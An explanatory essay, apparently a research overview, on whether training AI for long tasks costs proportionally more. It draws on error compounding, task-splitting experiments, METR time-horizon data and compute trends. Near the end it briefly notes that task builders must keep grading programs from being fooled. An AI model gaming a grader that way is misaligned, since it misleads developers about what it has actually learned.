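Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this formula to argue that small improvements in accuracy can be worth far more than they seem. A model that is 99% accurate per step completes 69 steps half the time. At 99.9%, it completes 693. On a test of single steps, the improvement is less than one percentage point, but the model can do tasks ten times as long. (The lengths depend heavily on the success rate. Someone who needs the whole task to succeed 99% of the time gets one step from the first model and ten from the second.)

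The last fraction of a percentage point of accuracy may take a great deal of training computation, even though the evidence above seems to suggest that a model trained on short skills can do long tasks with almost no extra training. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that when errors are rare, the length of task a model can do is roughly proportional to one divided by its error rate. They estimate from the Chinchilla measurements that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training computation. Computation would then grow much faster than task length. Doubling the length would take about 90 times as much, and going from 69 steps to 693 would take about three million times as much.

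The estimate is rough because it treats errors on separate tokens as independent and assumes that the developer only trains larger models on more data. Checking each step or letting the model reason before it answers are cheaper ways to reduce errors. In tests by Sinha and colleagues, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably carry out even four steps when it had to answer immediately, while DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, managed more than 100. Part of that gain comes from extra computation each time the model runs, so the developer has moved some of the expense from training to use.

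### Errors are not independent

The formula also assumes that a model is as accurate at the hundredth step as at the first. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of common words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn it is given one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models they tried did this almost perfectly on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best, with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its attempts. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, it would not have reached that failure rate until turn 69.

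Accuracy fell as the task went on, which may have been because the growing text confused the models or because their own earlier mistakes led to more. To distinguish between these explanations, the researchers rewrote the record of the earlier turns. With a completely correct record, the largest models were still almost perfect at the hundredth turn. As the researchers planted more wrong answers, accuracy at that turn fell in both large and small models. They call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning. A likely explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to continue a text in the same style, so it tends to continue a text full of mistakes with another mistake.

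*h1* provides similar evidence. Before training, the model solved 82.8% of single problems, so if its errors were independent, it should have solved 68.5% of chains of two. It solved only 35.1%. Linking problems can produce awkward numbers, which may explain some of the shortfall. But the copy trained on single problems got better at them and hardly improved at chains, so raising accuracy on single problems was not enough.

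Dependence between errors can also make a model better at long tasks than the formula predicts. Suppose a model understands the instructions in half its attempts, and is 99.9% accurate per step when it does and 90% accurate when it doesn't. Its average accuracy on the first step is about 95%, which under the formula would mean success in fewer than 1% of 100-step tasks. It would actually succeed in about 45%, almost always when it had understood the instructions. Predictions based on average accuracy on short tasks can therefore be too high or too low for long ones.

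### Are there skills that short tasks can't teach?

People who doubt that short training is enough often argue that a long project requires the worker to revise plans, notice mistakes made days earlier and divide the remaining time sensibly. Someone who does ten unrelated one-hour jobs, for example, never has to decide in the sixth hour whether to give up a plan they have spent five hours on. A model that practises only isolated steps gets no experience of any of this. It may also never have had to keep notes, because each exercise was short enough for it to see everything at once.

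Self-conditioning looks like this kind of problem, since it appears only after a model has made some mistakes. But Sinha and colleagues found that it disappeared in Qwen3 models that reason before answering. At the hundredth turn, these models were equally accurate whether the earlier answers in the record were all wrong or all right. They worked out each turn afresh, without referring to their earlier answers. Removing the old turns from the record also helped models that didn't reason. So a weakness that appeared only over many turns could be remedied within a single turn. However, the adding task is unusually simple. The model doesn't choose what to do next, and it gets no credit for correcting a mistake later, though correcting mistakes is an important part of most long jobs.

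A trainer can also create some of the conditions of a long project without running one. The model could start with a half-finished job that contains an error, and earn a reward for finding it. It could receive a plan together with new evidence against it, and decide whether to abandon the plan. It could also practice choosing what to leave out by doing a twenty-minute task with a ten-minute limit. The trainer can check whether the model found the error because she put it there. A decision to abandon a plan is much harder to grade, since she may have to run the project both ways, several times, to find out which choice was better.

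Some forecasters argue that skills such as planning and checking work should carry over especially well from short tasks to long ones. Whether a job takes two hours or two months, a person divides the work, tries a part, checks it, and then continues or changes the plan. The longer job repeats this cycle more often and at more levels, so a model that had learned it well on short jobs might need little more training for long ones. The argument is plausible, but nobody has shown that the cycle stays the same as jobs get longer. A bad plan in a two-hour job usually fails while the worker still remembers why she chose it, but in a two-month project it may keep producing respectable results for weeks.

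If some skills do require full-length practice, the cost depends on how many long attempts the model needs. By the rough calculation from Ord's figures, a million month-long attempts would produce about eleven times as much text as GPT-4's pretraining used. A thousand would produce only about 1% as much as the pretraining used, so most large developers could afford them.

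## Do the long tasks people do break into short pieces?

A model can learn a long task from short ones only if somebody can divide the long task into short ones. The school maths chains were easy to divide because the researchers had built them from separate problems, but most long jobs aren't made that way. Somebody has to work out where to divide them, which may take weeks for a big job. Each worker then has to learn enough about the rest of the job to do one piece of it, and may still misunderstand. Pieces that look right separately can also fail when combined.

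Researchers have measured some of these costs by splitting work among people.

### Ten minutes each on a puzzle

Goldhaber and Evans, in *solving math problems by relay*, describe an extreme version that the research organisation Ought tried between September and November 2018. Volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles from the website Project Euler, which take both an insight and a working program to solve. Each player had ten minutes, then handed the notes and code to somebody who hadn't seen any of the earlier work. Ought wanted to know whether people can do hard thinking in pieces that make sense on their own, because training methods such as iterated amplification depend on it.

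The 103 players worked for 48 hours in total, starting 40 problems and solving four. Goldhaber and Evans thought one player working alone would need between 20 and 90 minutes per problem, and 48 hours averages out to 72 minutes each. But the players spread their time unevenly. Fifteen of the problems had chains of five people or fewer, so some probably went unsolved only because they got too little time.

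In the longest chain, 41 players spent nearly seven hours in total on one puzzle, so lack of time doesn't explain their failure. One line of their code set a digit wrongly, and the mistake was still there when the last player finished. A player had to understand the puzzle, the method and the program to find it, and ten minutes was too short for that. Another participant recalled opening ten-page documents that took a whole turn to read. They made the most progress when somebody had left a clear next step, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers, which a newcomer could do without understanding the puzzle.

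A simple formula shows how much the length of a turn matters. If each worker has T minutes and needs r of them to catch up, only T − r minutes move the job forward, so the total work rises by a factor of

T / (T − r)

If catching up takes eight minutes, the job takes five times as much work with ten-minute turns, but only 1.15 times as much with one-hour turns. If catching up takes ten minutes, ten-minute turns never finish the job, however many people join in. The notes also get longer as the work goes on, so catching up tends to take longer unless somebody spends a turn tidying them, as a few of Ought's players did. We can therefore learn little from the relay's poor results about turns of a day or a week. Goldhaber and Evans conclude only that relay is probably less efficient for inexperienced players on puzzles like these, since they ran no rigorous comparison with people working alone.

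### Small pieces with the boundaries drawn in advance

In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Microtasking on Programming*, Aghayi and LaToza had 28 developers spend four hours building part of the software for an online shop. Half worked alone on ordinary assignments. The others worked in two teams of seven on much smaller pieces, such as adding one behaviour to one function and testing it.

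On average, a team of seven got 29.5 of the program's 39 behaviours working, between five and six times as many as the 5.3 a lone developer managed. Each team member produced about a quarter less per hour than a lone developer, so splitting the job raised total labour by about a third. Some of the extra labour went on rework, as only 54% of the code team members submitted was still there at the end. Reviewers who didn't know where the code came from found no significant difference in quality.

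The small pieces also cut the time it took to get started. Team members finished their first piece after 44 minutes on average, while lone developers finished their first assignment after 164 minutes. This comparison overstates the teams' advantage, because a first piece averaged seven lines of code and a first assignment averaged 51. But the lone developers also spent a long time reading through the program, which the team members never had to do.

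Finishing in less than a fifth of the time took only a third more labour. That figure excludes the work of preparing the split, which Aghayi and LaToza didn't study. In systems of this kind, a client usually decides beforehand what the main functions are and what form of data passes between them. The experiment also left out maintenance, where a developer has to understand a program that other people have been changing for years. Earlier research that Aghayi and LaToza cite found that developers still know a project only superficially after four months and may need three years to become fluent in it.

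### A book in two hundred passages

A program can be split at its functions, but it is less obvious where to split a novel. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) used a fixed rule to divide each book into about 200 passages of some 600 tokens. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage, then summarised those summaries in groups of 10 to 13, and so on until there was one summary of the whole book. The model was also given its summaries of earlier passages as context.

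Splitting the books made training much cheaper, because a person can judge the summary of a short passage quickly but has to read the whole book to judge a summary of it. The researchers estimated that judging whole-book summaries would cost more than 50 times as much per example. They treated every piece as a separate attempt, so the reward for summarising a passage didn't depend on how the summary of the whole book turned out. The training also carried over to pieces the model hadn't practised on. A copy trained by reinforcement learning only on the opening passages, and on combining their summaries, did about as well on whole books as a copy trained on pieces from every part of the book and every level of summary.

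On average, even the best model's summaries were much worse than people's. The researchers took 40 popular books published in 2020 and paid two people to read each one, write a summary and rate the others from 1 to 7. Just over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and just over 15% scored 5, marks that people's summaries sometimes got too. A model trained only to imitate people's summaries did worse still. Its best summary of Barack Obama's memoir has two sentences about a woman with breast cancer and doesn't mention the 2008 election.

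The whole-book summaries also scored lower than the separate pieces. During training, people judged each piece only against the text the model had been given. A mistake in one passage was carried through every later stage, so a summary of summaries could match its input and still be wrong about the book. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, for example, somebody asks the main character for her hand. The rest of the chapter shows that this is an invitation to dance, but the model had only the passage and reported a marriage proposal.

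A longer passage would prevent that mistake, but Wu and colleagues describe others that are harder to avoid. A detail early in a detective story may turn out to matter only at the end. Resentment between two characters may build up through small remarks, each too minor for a chapter summary, so the book's main theme is lost at the first stage. A reader who has finished the detective story can go back for the clue because she now knows what to look for, but a reader who has only the chapter summaries has no reason to look for the resentment.

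GPT-3 needed these short passages because it could take in only 2,048 tokens at once. Later models can read a whole novel, so nobody has to split this job now. The same losses could still affect work that leaves a much longer record, such as a lawsuit or a large engineering project.

### A million moves without a mistake

Losing the earlier context does no harm if the current situation contains everything a worker needs. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, for one move at a time. Each request contained the rules, a strategy for the whole puzzle, the previous move and the current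 position. The model replied with the next move and the resulting position, and both went into the next request.

A model that gets 99.9% of moves right would still make about a thousand mistakes in a million moves. The program therefore asked for each move several times, and accepted an answer only when it was three votes ahead of any other. It also threw away answers that were unusually long or in the wrong format, since these were wrong more often. If the model is right with probability p, and all its wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

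1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

where k is the lead required. When p is 0.999, a lead of two votes gives the system a 35% chance of finishing the whole puzzle without a mistake, and a lead of three gives it a 99.9% chance. The lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so the running cost rises only slightly faster than the length of the task. The system finished the puzzle without a single error.

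Small pieces were essential to this because two votes agree only if the answers match exactly, and a long answer is likely to contain a mistake. By the paper's cost formula, a model with p at 0.999 would need nearly twice as much computation if each answer covered 1,000 moves, and nearly 15,000 times as much if each covered 10,000.

GPT-4.1 mini didn't need training on million-move tasks to do this, so the result supports the view that short skills can be enough. But Meyerson and colleagues had already done the parts that are hardest in real work. They decided what counted as a step and put the strategy in every request. The puzzle was also easy to divide, because the position of the disks includes everything that matters about the previous half-million moves, so the model can continue without reviewing them. *LEAD* (2026) describes the same scheme for another puzzle, Checkers Jumping, and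 explains that discarding the history stops a model's earlier errors from causing new ones. Most jobs, however, require some of that history.

Voting also works only if the model's mistakes are more or less random. In two runs on 10,000 sampled moves, GPT-4.1 mini got no move wrong in both. In the full puzzle, though, one move took 18 rounds of voting. If the model had favoured a wrong answer on that move, extra votes would have made that answer more certain to win.

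Meyerson and colleagues have also tried having models work out how to split a task. In early tests on multiplying large numbers, some agents proposed ways to divide the problem and others voted on the proposals. The researchers call the results promising, but leave open whether some important problems can't be split this way, or would take too much computation to split.

### Very large programming jobs in 2026

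The best evidence that splitting works on commercially valuable tasks comes from software engineering (SWE). In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated what publicly available models could do at the start of March. He thought they had an even chance of completing some programming jobs that would take a person between a month and several years, for about what the person would cost. Those jobs are around 20 times longer than the models' time horizon on METR's tasks. His estimate covered only jobs that need no new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check, and he thought the jobs they could complete 90% of the time were much shorter.

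An AI system does such a job by writing a large set of tests and then working on whatever fails. Most of its bad decisions show up as failed tests, and it can keep working until the tests pass. Greenblatt tried this on two projects of a kind he thought would take three to 30 person-years. By his estimate, the system did three to 12 months of useful work. One resulting program came close to a large commercial product in some respects, but had bugs and lacked some features. The other was mostly worse than the best free program of its type. Both had poor code, though he says he has since found ways to improve it.

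Even his highest estimate is only a third of the smallest job in that range, so his tests are evidence of months of progress on very large jobs rather than of finishing them. He chose not to say what the projects were, so nobody else can check his figures. He also spent an hour or two writing instructions, and sometimes had to remind the system what mattered or tell it to carry on.

Poor code matters more if people have to keep working on it. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. AI agents from early 2025 often wrote working code for these tasks, but the projects couldn't easily use it as it stood because it lacked tests, broke the formatting rules or was of low general quality. Those agents were much weaker than the ones Greenblatt used, but his projects had a similar problem. Tests of a program's current behavior don't show whether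 the next programmer will struggle to change it.

A reader replied to Greenblatt that these jobs might be shorter than they look. The reader proposed measuring a project's length by the least time each person would need to work on it if the supply of people were unlimited. To copy an existing program, a newcomer could pick one failing test, look at how the original behaves, write the missing part and run all the tests to check that nothing else broke. That might take a few days, so by this measure a job that takes one person a year might have a length of only a few days or a week. The reader expected such a team to make a huge number of mistakes in whatever the tests didn't cover and to write code that was hard to maintain, which is roughly what AI systems were doing.

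Greenblatt thought this could well be right, but objected to the unlimited labour because he was talking about systems that cost no more than a person. He suggested giving each member of the imaginary team one week and capping the total labour at about 100 times what the job normally takes. The reader didn't expect splitting to slow these jobs down very much. The relay formula shows that the cap is generous. If each person needs 20 hours of a 40-hour week to catch up, the total labour only doubles. It would rise a hundredfold only if catching up took all but 24 minutes of the week.

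Greenblatt added that AI systems may lose less in a handover than people do, because they very quickly learn the state of a project from a clear written account. This lowers r for whatever earlier workers wrote down, but not for what they knew and never recorded.

The disagreement affects how much we can infer about training cost from these successes. Greenblatt points out that a developer can use easy checks as rewards in training, and the finished system can also use them to correct its own work. The reader thought the very longest jobs succeeded mainly because they were easy to split and delegate. If so, the successes are good evidence that short skills are enough for jobs that are easy to split, but weak evidence about other jobs.

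### Can a system chain eight-hour jobs without limit?

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog argued that if a system can reliably do eight hours' work, a coordinating program should be able to cut a project of any length into eight-hour pieces and hand them out. The commenter guessed, without much confidence, that most tasks would split this way, and expected the time horizon on well-specified tasks to rise sharply once it reached a threshold like eight hours.

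An AI system with a 50% time horizon of eight hours would fail at half of the eight-hour pieces. A year's work of 2,000 hours contains 250 such pieces. If a check catches every failure and the system tries again, it needs about 500 attempts, which only doubles the cost. If the check misses one failure in ten, about 9% of the pieces it accepts are faulty, so the finished project contains about 23 faulty pieces. How much harm they do depends on whether later pieces rely on them and whether somebody can trace a fault to its source. In Ought's relay, dozens of players missed the faulty line.

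The coordinator also needs to know how to divide the work. For an ordinary accounting program this may be easy, because programmers have built thousands of them. For a new kind of product, the coordinator may need weeks of trial and error to find out what the parts are. That is itself a task much longer than eight hours, so the coordinator would have to split it as well. It might make a rough plan, have workers try some of it, and revise the plan based on what they report, though each revision can make finished pieces useless.

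The commenter also asked what a week of work that can't be split would look like. One example might be finding the cause of a fault that appears only when several parts of a large system interact. If it takes six days of experiments to understand the system well enough, no worker limited to eight hours could find the cause alone. A series of workers could find it by leaving notes, provided that they recorded the right things. This is difficult before anyone knows the cause, since an odd result that seemed irrelevant may turn out to be the clue. If they recorded everything, each new worker would have more notes to read.

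None of this rules out very long chains. If each worker spends one hour of an eight-hour turn catching up, the total labour rises by only a seventh. If catching up takes seven and a half hours, the task needs sixteen times as much labour, and if it takes all eight, no time is left for new work. So the argument for chaining is strong where newcomers need to know little, but fails where learning what they need takes a whole turn or longer.

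### Which jobs split well?

The cases so far differ in how much effort it takes to check a part, whether the boundaries between parts stay fixed, and how much a newcomer has to know about earlier work.

| Job | Check on each part | Boundary between parts | What a newcomer must know | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Repeated votes | Position of the disks | That position and the strategy | No errors in a million moves |
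| Online shop | Tests and reviews | Functions and data formats set in advance | One function | About a third more labour |
| Copying a program | Tests against the original | The original's behaviour, though not its internal design | Usually one feature | Months of useful work, poor code |
| Summarising a novel | Comparison with the passage, but not the book | Fixed passages | The story so far | Mostly well below people's summaries |
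| Ought's puzzles | None until the final answer | Whatever the last player left | The puzzle, the method and the code | 4 of 40 solved |

This pattern is suggestive at best, because the jobs differ in many other ways and the workers were sometimes people and sometimes models of very different ability. We also can't tell which of the three features matters most, because most of the jobs that went well had all three.

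Accumulated knowledge is a fairly small obstacle to dividing up the writing of a novel, because nearly everything a successor needs is in the draft. A person might take seven hours to read 100,000 words, which leaves one hour of an eight-hour turn for writing, but a model can read them in far less time. The boundaries between pieces are harder to fix, because a writer who changes the ending may have to change the opening chapters too, and characters often develop in ways the outline didn't allow for. Checking the pieces is the hardest part, because an editor can tell whether a chapter is well written but has to read the rest of the novel to know whether its slow pace is justified. So a model trained on chapters might learn to write a consistent novel but not a good one.

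A company already splits its work into pieces. Payroll, deliveries and customer accounts have settled procedures, and somebody can check each within days or weeks. But the people who do this work usually stay for years and learn things that never appear in a job description, such as which supplier is always late. The pieces of work also change when the company enters a new market or loses an important customer. Running the company is the hardest work to split, because whoever decides what the departments should do has to know something about all of them, and may wait years to find out if the decision was right.

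A research programme breaks less completely into short pieces. Greenblatt notes that once somebody has specified an experiment exactly, writing an efficient program for it is close to the kind of job that AI systems already do well. But there is often no easy way to check which experiment is worth running, each result can change the plan for later experiments, and researchers rely on a sense of what has failed before, which they seldom write down in full.

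Greenblatt's trials with AI research fit this division. In one, he set his system to improve something in AI development that was already well optimised. Progress was easy to measure, but the system achieved only what a strong professional would do in a few days to a little over a week. It was weakest at finding good ideas, choosing which to pursue and deciding how long to spend on each. It spent most of its time on small adjustments.

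On smaller, more straightforward safety research projects, Greenblatt's system could do pieces of work that would take a person between a day and a few weeks. He often made up for its poor judgement by having it do the work much more thoroughly than a person would, including a good deal that wasn't very useful. Spending more on running a system can therefore substitute for some judgement, as long as each experiment is cheap. When an experiment takes a month on thousands of processors, trying everything is too expensive, so a developer who wants better choices has to train the model to make them.

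## Has the cost of training risen with the length of tasks AI systems can do?

If training cost rose in proportion to task length, developers' spending on training should have grown about as fast as the length of the tasks their models can do. Those tasks have become much longer since 2024, at least in software. METR's time horizon is the best public record of this change, though it measures how long the tasks take people, which isn't what developers pay for.

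### How METR calculates a time horizon

Most of the published figures come from a suite of 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. A model tries each task several times, and each try counts as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve to the results. A note on the method by METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to

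chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The length of task that the model completes 80% of the time is h × (1/4)^(1/β), which is a quarter of h if β is 1 and a tenth of h if β is 0.6. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, had a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% but only a little over an hour at 80%.

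The curve averages over large differences between tasks of the same length. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR reports that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Within that range, GPT-5's success depended more on what a task required than on its length.

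### The record since 2025

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
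| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes | often a factor of two either way |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from a table that METR (2026) published in January. In March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, which had penalised steep curves and so made every curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and affected earlier ones less. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes this correction. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the horizon rose about twelvefold in a year, doubling roughly every 102 days.

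That number is uncertain because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and relied on estimates for the rest. According to the March note, most such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, and the longest estimates are probably too high. Leaving out the tasks whose solutions are public cuts Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, which would make the rise about sevenfold. Nearly all of that drop comes from a handful of machine-learning engineering problems on which the model did extremely well. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

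The growth rate seems more secure than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR's harder tasks went to more skilled people, a possible bias that the check did not test.

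METR updated its time horizon chart in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and more open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful.

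Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that progress on real work has been much slower. He cites OpenAI's data on its internal research tasks, which show that the length of task AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. If he is right, the twelvefold rise describes tidy, checkable software tasks, and the record is weaker evidence about the cost of training AI to do long research projects.

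### Did training computation grow as fast?

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the computation used to train frontier models grows four- to fivefold a year. Even at fivefold a year, training computation would have grown less than half as much as the time horizon did between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6.

If the computation needed for training grew in strict proportion to task length, and methods stayed the same, tasks 12 times as long should have needed 12 times the computation. Under Cotra's formula, a developer with only five times as much computation could train a system for the longer tasks only by using a model about 60% as large as before.

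However, the comparison depends a good deal on where it starts. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling roughly every seven months since 2019, and suggested that the trend might have sped up in 2024. The January 2026 figures imply these rates:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
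| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

Over the whole period, the horizon grew slightly more slowly than training computation. It has grown faster than computation only since about 2023. Lengthening the horizon by the same factor may also not always be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks of two minutes and tasks of 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early doublings may have taken less computation for this reason, but this doesn't explain the rise since Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose horizon was already past that range.

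Better training methods could explain why task length rose twelvefold while computation rose only fivefold. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that they make each unit of computation about 3.5 times as productive every year, with a confidence interval from about two to 37. At that rate, five times the computation is equivalent to 17.5 times as much under the old methods, which is more than the twelvefold increase that strict proportionality would require. The estimate is partly circular, because it comes from METR's horizons, but an earlier study of language models arrived at a similar figure. The record is therefore compatible with the claim that, with methods held fixed, longer tasks require proportionally more computation to learn. It also suggests that methods have improved quickly enough that developers haven't needed the full increase.

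The share of training computation that goes to long attempts is also uncertain, because developers don't publish it. Suppose a developer uses 2 of its 100 units of training computation on long attempts one year. The next year it has 500 units and makes the same number of attempts at tasks 12 times as long. If the computation per attempt grows in strict proportion to task length, the long attempts take 24 units, which is still under 5% of the total. The computation used to practise long tasks could therefore rise exactly as the strict thesis says without being visible in the total. There are also no public estimates of training computation for the closed frontier models of 2026, so the fivefold figure for the latest year is extrapolated from an older trend.

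Another weakness of METR's measure as evidence on cost is that one model can have very different horizons in different kinds of work. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein recalled that models with horizons of hours on METR's tasks managed only a couple of minutes on OSWorld, which tests the use of ordinary software by looking at the screen and clicking. The developer paid for both abilities in the same training cost. The time a task takes a person can't be what determined that cost, or the model would have learned the clicking tasks among the first.

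### What happens when the training methods stay the same?

Whitfill and colleagues also compared models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The models in a family differ in size and training computation, but their developers trained them in much the same way. The researchers ran METR's tasks on the Llama models, less carefully than METR usually does, and otherwise inferred time horizons from other benchmark scores. Across about four orders of magnitude of computation, the results fit a power law fairly well:

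time horizon ∝ (training computation)^0.45

If computation grew in strict proportion to the horizon, the exponent would be 1. With an exponent of 0.45, doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times as much computation, and a twelvefold increase takes roughly 240 times as much. With fixed methods, longer horizons seem to need considerably more computation than even strict proportionality implies.

But this is the computation needed for a generally better model, and it's weak evidence of how much is needed to practise long tasks. Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 trained mostly by predicting text, with feedback at every token. A larger model in either family has a longer horizon without having trained on longer attempts. The likely reason, which Fogelson and colleagues give, is that extra computation makes errors rarer at each step. Their estimate of 90 times the computation for each doubling is about 20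 times the measured one, perhaps because real errors aren't independent and models correct some of their mistakes.

If the exponent of 0.45 still held in 2025, five times the computation would have lengthened the horizon by a factor of only 2.1. For the horizon to grow 12-fold, training methods would also have had to become nearly 50 times as efficient in a year. Even the sevenfold rise on METR's private tasks would have required them to become about 15 times as efficient. Both figures are far above the estimated 3.5, though within its wide interval or not far outside it. It seems more likely that reinforcement learning on software tasks changed the relationship, and that two families from 2024 are a poor guide to later models. The fit also levels off slightly at the top. Whitfill and colleagues suggest this may be because Llama models of all sizes trained on the same text, so the ratio of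 data to parameters varied. Adjusting for that improved the fit, but a curve with diminishing returns still matched the points slightly better than a straight line.

The same paper reports that OpenAI's total research computation and the time horizon of its models grew at nearly the same rate between 2018 and 2025, which looks more like strict proportionality. Most of that computation went on experiments, though. In one calculation, Whitfill and colleagues assume that training accounts for only a tenth of it. They theorize that computation improves models both through the training run and through the experiments researchers use to find better methods. A method that reduces the computation needed to learn long tasks may itself have taken a lot of computation to discover, and people usually leave that out when they count training cost.

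Evidence from Anthropic is relevant to the size of this hidden cost. METR spent 11 weeks investigating inside the company before publishing its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation wasn't the reason, and attributed most of the acceleration to researchers' use of AI.

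Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI helped but thinks METR gives it too much credit. Researchers who work faster need more computation to test their ideas, so Anthropic would have had good reason to buy more. He uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by 46%, while doubling both doubles it. He estimates that this lowers AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. Both accounts are compatible with a training run that costs no more than the old trend, but in Tadepalli's version much of the improvement still comes from buying computation.

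### The price of practising one long task

Another approach is to add up the cost of a model's attempts at a single task. On Redwood Research's blog, Greenblatt guessed that the computation for training a model on one hard software task might cost $10 to $1,000. He assumed that the model makes 100 to 1,000 long attempts, each costing between ten cents and a dollar.

A commenter thought this was too low by a factor of 10 to 100. The commenter argued that developers would probably want around 100 rounds of training with about 100 attempts each, or 10,000 attempts in total, which would cost between $1,000 and $10,000 at Greenblatt's prices. The difference may partly come from how attempts per task are counted. A round usually mixes several tasks, so the 10,000 attempts and their cost are divided among them. The model would try a single task 10,000 times only if every round consisted entirely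 of attempts at that task.

Neither figure is specifically for a month-long task. If one attempt at a task that takes a person eight hours costs a dollar, and the cost rises in proportion to human time, then an attempt at a task that takes a working month of 167 hours would cost about $21.

| Cost of one attempt | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | $10 | $100 | $1,000 |
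| $1 (eight-hour task) | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| $21 (month-long task) | $2,100 | $21,000 | $210,000 |

Practising 10,000 different month-long tasks would cost about $210 million with 1,000 attempts at each task, or $2.1 billion with 10,000 attempts at each. These figures assume that cost rises in strict proportion to task length, yet they are far below Karnofsky's million trillion dollars, mostly because they assume fewer attempts. A pretrained model that already succeeds occasionally may need thousands of attempts, whereas Cotra's formula requires billions of data points even for her video-game model.

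A dollar per attempt may be too low. Rein said that METR's longer runs cost at most a tenth of an expert's pay, which would be up to $80 for an eight-hour task if the expert charges $100 an hour. That is an upper limit at the prices outsiders pay, and a developer using its own machines pays less. But at $80 per attempt, the figures in the last two rows would all be 80 times higher, and a large programme of month-long practice would be unaffordable.

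One of Greenblatt's readers asked whether learning month-long work requires running the practice environment for a month, and expected an astronomical cost if so. It usually wouldn't, since models work several times faster than people. At five times human speed, an attempt at a month of work (167 hours) takes about 33 hours. A hundred consecutive rounds would still take more than four and a half months, even if the developer could easily afford the computation. A faster model also doesn't shorten the wait for a customer to reply or a laboratory culture to grow.

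These estimates leave out the cost of building the tasks. Rein said that METR spent between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars paying people to do its main set of tasks, and that creating the tasks was harder and more expensive. A developer who spends $1,000 on computation for a task could easily spend more on writing it and making sure that the grading program can't be fooled. A month-long task is presumably harder to write and grade than a short one, so longer tasks may cost more to build even where computation is cheap.

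### Do successful long tasks cost more to run?

The cost of each attempt at a task matters to the developer training a model as well as to the customer using it. An analysis on Redwood Research's blog found that, among tasks AI systems completed, the cost of running the system relative to the cost of human labour on the same task didn't rise with task length. This is evidence against the fear that models need disproportionately more computation as tasks get longer, though a constant ratio still means that a task ten times as long costs ten times as much to run.

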